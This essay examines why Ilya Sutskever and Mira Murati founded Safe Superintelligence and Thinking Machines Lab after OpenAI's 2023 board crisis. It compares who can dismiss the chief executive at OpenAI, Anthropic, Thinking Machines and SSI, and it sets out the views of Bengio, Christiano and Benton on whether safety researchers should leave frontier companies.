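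Money is a rival explanation for both departures. In *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), Don Butler of the investment firm Thomvest Ventures described how Murati's backers might have reasoned. If her company failed, a buyer like Microsoft would probably still pay one or two billion dollars for the team. Start-up investors usually have the right to recover their money from a sale before the founders receive anything, so her backers could expect to lose little and might end up owning part of the next Google. With backers who thought this way, a well-known researcher could leave a good job without having a grievance. Abundant money made both labs possible, but it doesn't explain why Sutskever stopped directing his team six months before he left.

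### What the labs set out to do

SSI's aim predates the crisis. Sutskever was already working on how to control superintelligence in July 2023, when he began co-leading the Superalignment team. When Musk's lawyer asked him what SSI was for, he answered, "To do a new and different kind of research." Pressed on what that meant, he said he had "a new idea of how to do things" and wanted to try it. He mentioned neither Altman nor OpenAI. He had good reason to be brief as a witness whose lawyer was objecting to most questions, but the much longer explanation of his research he gave Patel, in an interview published almost two months later, was also technical.

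The SSI founders' promise to sell nothing before superintelligence looks more like a reaction to OpenAI, though it addresses a different complaint from the one in the Sutskever memo. Leike, the team's other leader, had protested that safety came second to "shiny products", and a month later SSI promised to protect its work from "short-term commercial pressures". OpenAI was also becoming more commercial. When SSI launched, Hetzner noted recent reports that Altman wanted to change OpenAI's legal structure, which could allow a public share sale.

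Sutskever told the jury that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", WIRED reported. That belief, and his team's failure to get the computing power it requested, would have given him a reason to found a lab where no products competed for computing power, even if the board had never dismissed Altman. The crisis also contributed indirectly, since people familiar with the team said its shortages grew worse after Sutskever lost his influence.

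Less evidence connects the crisis with what Thinking Machines does. Murati had spent years turning OpenAI's research into products, and her company sells tools that let customers train models themselves. The company argues that too few laboratories know how to train the best models, but that argument is about technical knowledge, and she has not tied it to the crisis. She may have concluded that more people should be able to build such systems after watching a handful of people fight over the leading AI company for a weekend.

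### Safety or honesty

The 2023 dispute was mainly about honesty. Toner criticised Altman's lack of candour and resistance to oversight, Murati said her complaints were about management, not safety, and the law firm WilmerHale blamed a breakdown in trust. Sutskever came closest to a complaint about safety when he testified, as Reuters reported, that Altman's conduct did not serve any grand goal, including safe AGI. Murati's text saying that the directors did not want Altman's "hand on agi" suggests that they were also concerned about safety.

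The complaints about safety and honesty are connected because outside directors largely depend on honest reports to judge safety. The law article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) distinguishes between directors who have the wrong motives and directors who don't know enough. Outsiders with no money in a company may care more about the public than its founders do, but they know less about its products. A chief executive who misreports a safety review therefore makes it harder for outside directors to do their job of stopping a reckless release.

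That is a good argument for a chief executive who tells the truth, and for directors who can find out when he doesn't, but not yet for a new research programme. The head of a lab could be honest or dishonest whether or not it sells products like ChatGPT. If distrust of Altman had been the main reason for SSI, its founders would probably have explained how staff, investors or the public could check on them. In its founding statement, SSI promised to keep safety ahead of capabilities, but it named no directors and described no such check.

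The dispute over the Superalignment team justifies a safety-focused lab much more directly, because it was about how much OpenAI would spend on safety research. Sutskever has said less about it than about his other grievances. He may have founded SSI partly because of it, but he has not said so. The evidence is his remark to the jury and the close match between what his team lacked and what SSI offers.

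### Who joined

Only one of Sutskever's two co-founders, Daniel Levy, came from OpenAI. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had demanded Altman's return, and some may have been wary of working for a man who had voted to remove him. But SSI also wanted to be small. When Nvidia invested in July 2026, Levy wrote that "deep learning happens when a small, cracked [extremely skilled] team operates a big computer" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). With that philosophy, SSI would not have hired hundreds of people from OpenAI even if they had all been willing.

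Murati recruited about 20 people from OpenAI for the launch of Thinking Machines Lab. Many had worked under her, and her name had been first on the staff letter supporting Altman, so they probably did not join her because of a shared opposition to him.

Better evidence of this came in January 2026, when three of her early colleagues, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, went back to OpenAI while Altman was still running it. Going back so soon would be strange if they had left because they thought Altman was dishonest, although people do sometimes return to a manager they distrust, particularly for more money or after a quarrel with the next one. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) treated the episode as part of a "cutthroat struggle for AI talent", which explains much of the movement in both directions.

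### Who controls Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation. Weiss thinks the legal form matters less than people assume, because directors of an ordinary American corporation can already put safety first if they can plausibly claim it will pay off in the long term. Who decides matters more, and at Thinking Machines that appears to be Murati.

*Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* (The Information, 2025) cites documents, seen by potential investors, that gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. If there were four other directors with one vote each, she would have five of the nine votes. She could win any vote she took part in, however large the board became.

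The Information also reported that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times as many votes as ordinary shares, according to Garfinkle. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and at that ratio the founders would outvote everyone else if they voted together and owned at least about 1 percent of the company. It isn't public how they divided the shares, or whether the co-founders who left kept theirs.

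These were the terms on offer in spring 2025, when the deal valued the company at $10 billion. The deal closed that July at a $12 billion valuation, and other terms may also have changed. The company declined to comment to Garfinkle and has not publicly confirmed the final terms. Murati's reported refusal to give Zoph the final say on technical decisions is consistent with the special vote, but a chief executive with an ordinary board majority could also have refused him.

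On the reported terms, the directors could not dismiss Murati the way OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman unless she abstained or voted for it herself. Nnamdi Okike of the venture firm 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that such an arrangement "invalidates the core function of the board", because the other directors no longer have any real part in major decisions.

The crisis would help explain why Murati wanted this protection. OpenAI's directors replaced her after about two and a half days as interim chief executive, and she later complained that nobody could trust their process. But there is a simpler explanation unrelated to OpenAI. A start-up that raises money repeatedly tends to give each new group of investors a board seat, until investors outnumber the founders on the board. Greg Sands, a venture investor for 25 years, told Garfinkle that Murati's clause would prevent this. He had first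 seen a similar clause only that spring, in a different deal.

Other founders, who were not at OpenAI during the board crisis, have secured similar protection. Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI*, a briefing for investors, objects that nobody will be able to dismiss Musk from SpaceX without his consent, because his special shares carry ten votes each. Murati had the bargaining power to ask for similar protection. Her experience at OpenAI may have made her more eager to use that power, but she has not said so.

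Her control may not last, because investors can insist on more conventional rules in a later funding round, especially if the company has done badly. They could do so in return for the billions that Thinking Machines has been trying to raise, but Murati is well placed to refuse because the company has more than tripled in value.

### Who controls Safe Superintelligence

Much less is public about SSI. Gleanmark's *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a trademark listing, records it as a corporation but does not specify whether it is a public benefit corporation. The "Inc." in its name doesn't settle this, since Thinking Machines Lab, which is a public benefit corporation, uses it too. SSI has not named its directors or disclosed any special voting rights. Its investors have presumably negotiated some influence over the company, but the extent is not public.

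When Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, Sutskever refused, although Daniel Gross, then the chief executive, had "in some sense said yes". SSI stayed independent, so Sutskever evidently had more power than Gross. Sutskever may have controlled enough votes to block the sale, or Meta may not have wanted the company without him.

Nobody outside SSI can therefore say whether its directors could legally dismiss Sutskever, but in practice it might not matter much. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* attributes Altman's return to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with money and computing power, and to "an irreplaceable labor force". Weiss similarly concludes that even directors who care only about the public interest may give in if the alternative is the company failing. SSI's directors would be in a weaker position than OpenAI's were, because SSI has no product or revenue and its investors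 are paying largely for Sutskever. Dismissing him might therefore destroy most of what the directors were trying to protect.

Murati's special vote would matter most if her colleagues and investors had turned against her, which is when an ordinary board would be most likely to act against her. She would hardly need it if her staff threatened to resign on her behalf, as OpenAI's did for Altman, who had nothing like it and was back within five days.

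### Shear and Anthropic's founders

Emmett Shear's later career helps to test how much the crisis mattered. Shear replaced Murati as interim chief executive and led OpenAI only until the board agreed to Altman's return. He later founded Softmax, a company that works on AI alignment. He had argued in public for slowing down AI development before the directors hired him, so his interest in the subject predated the crisis, as Sutskever's did. That interest could explain why he founded Softmax, even if he had no grievance against Altman. This is only one case, however, and Shear saw the crisis from the inside, so it may still have influenced him.

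Anthropic is the more useful comparison. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, more than two years before the crisis. There had been tension over who should run OpenAI's research, but the board had not tried to remove anyone. Senior people who disagreed with OpenAI's leaders were already leaving to start rivals, and investors were willing to fund them. This makes it more plausible that Sutskever and Murati could have started their own labs without the crisis.

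Anthropic's founders made a different choice about control. In September 2023, two months before the crisis, the company described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in it. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) examined the arrangement in November 2026, when Anthropic began selling shares to the public. The trust is meant to have five members and can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

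A majority chosen by the trust could therefore dismiss Amodei. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character, and Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees. It is unclear from the prospectus whether the directors would have the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The trust has never faced a staff revolt. It may turn out to be as weak as OpenAI's old board, but it is a more serious attempt at outside control than anything Sutskever or Murati has announced.

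OpenAI has also rebuilt some of its formal checks. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. Altman or someone he designates still makes the initial decision that a model is safe enough. Many directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity law, warned Stokel-Walker that such directors might find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

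| Company | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Could they dismiss the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Charity controlling a capped-profit company | The directors themselves | Yes, and they did |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The nonprofit | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Public benefit corporation | A trust chooses four; shareholders choose three | Yes |
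| Thinking Machines Lab | Public benefit corporation | Not public; founders reportedly have 100 votes per share | Reportedly not without Murati's vote |
| Safe Superintelligence | Corporation; public benefit status not public | Not public | Not public |

On paper, then, it is easier to dismiss Altman today than Murati, if the reports about her vote are right.

### The case for founding another lab

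A senior employee may decide that the head of an AI company should not be in charge of AGI. At OpenAI, Murati had tried telling Altman what was wrong and the directors had tried removing him, but neither worked. Staying means doing work that makes a distrusted leader more powerful, and retiring leaves that work to somebody else. A new lab lets the employee keep working on the technology under trusted leaders, and perhaps show other companies a safer way to build it. Sutskever probably came closest to making this argument when he testified that a saint would find it very hard to end up in charge of AGI but that it was worth trying.

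One objection is that a new lab also adds a competitor. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If he is right, a well-funded new lab makes the problem worse even when its founder means well.

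Safe Superintelligence also depends on Sutskever's judgement. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified that OpenAI's co-founders thought no single person should control AGI. They were refusing Musk, who by Altman's account had even wanted control to pass to his children after his death, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported. Sutskever was one of those co-founders, and the company he now runs has not disclosed whether anyone can overrule him.

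It is not obvious that the public should consider Sutskever and Murati more candid than Altman. In 2024 Sutskever declared his confidence in OpenAI under Altman, and Murati told staff that she and Altman had a strong partnership. Both were much harsher under oath. They had understandable reasons for discretion, and praising a boss is less serious than misreporting a safety review. But anyone who thinks an AI company's safety depends on its leader's honesty should want more evidence than the founder's word.

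SSI has stayed out of the race for customers, as its supporters can point out, but it still competes for researchers and chips. It expects Nvidia's investment to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. A breakthrough at SSI could also speed up its rivals once they knew it was possible.

Another reply is that the race was already under way, so one more small lab makes little difference. SSI, with about 50 employees, can reasonably say this today. Anthropic could have said the same in 2021, and it now builds some of the strongest models in the world. If SSI or Thinking Machines succeeds as its founders intend, it will not stay marginal either.

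The best reply is that somebody should try a different approach. If the largest companies all use similar methods and those methods can't produce a controllable superintelligence, a lab that had spent years on something else would be very useful. This argument supports SSI more than Thinking Machines, because Sutskever claims to have a different technical idea. But other companies would benefit only if SSI shared what it learned about safety, and so far it has published nothing. Thinking Machines has shared more of its work, but it has a weaker claim to a radically new approach.

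### Leaving without founding a competitor

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in October 2026 that researchers who prioritize safety should leave the leading AI companies (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He was addressing researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He acknowledged good reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that only insiders have. But he thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release.

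Bengio also wrote that each American company believes it has to win because only it would use the technology morally. He rejected that belief and said none of them is prepared to build AI safely. By that reasoning, Sutskever was right to leave OpenAI, but his good intentions were not enough to justify starting another company.

Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It has no shareholders, and the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October. This removes one source of pressure, but people still have to trust the founder, and Bengio himself describes LawZero as running its "own race". OpenAI also began as a nonprofit without shareholders, and turned to investors when its founders decided that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. LawZero plans to raise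 billions more, so it may face a similar choice.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made nearly the opposite decision a month before Bengio's appeal, when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

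Bengio and Christiano largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether people inside a leading company can change what it does. The Superalignment team's history supports both of them. Its leaders stayed for months while OpenAI refused their requests for computing power, which supports Bengio's doubts. But OpenAI dissolved the team within days of their resignations, which supports Christiano, since leaving did not help the work either. Unlike anyone on Sutskever's team, Christiano has a seat on a committee with explicit authority to stop a release. OpenAI's directors also had explicit authority in 2023, but their decision to fire Sam Altman lasted less than a week.
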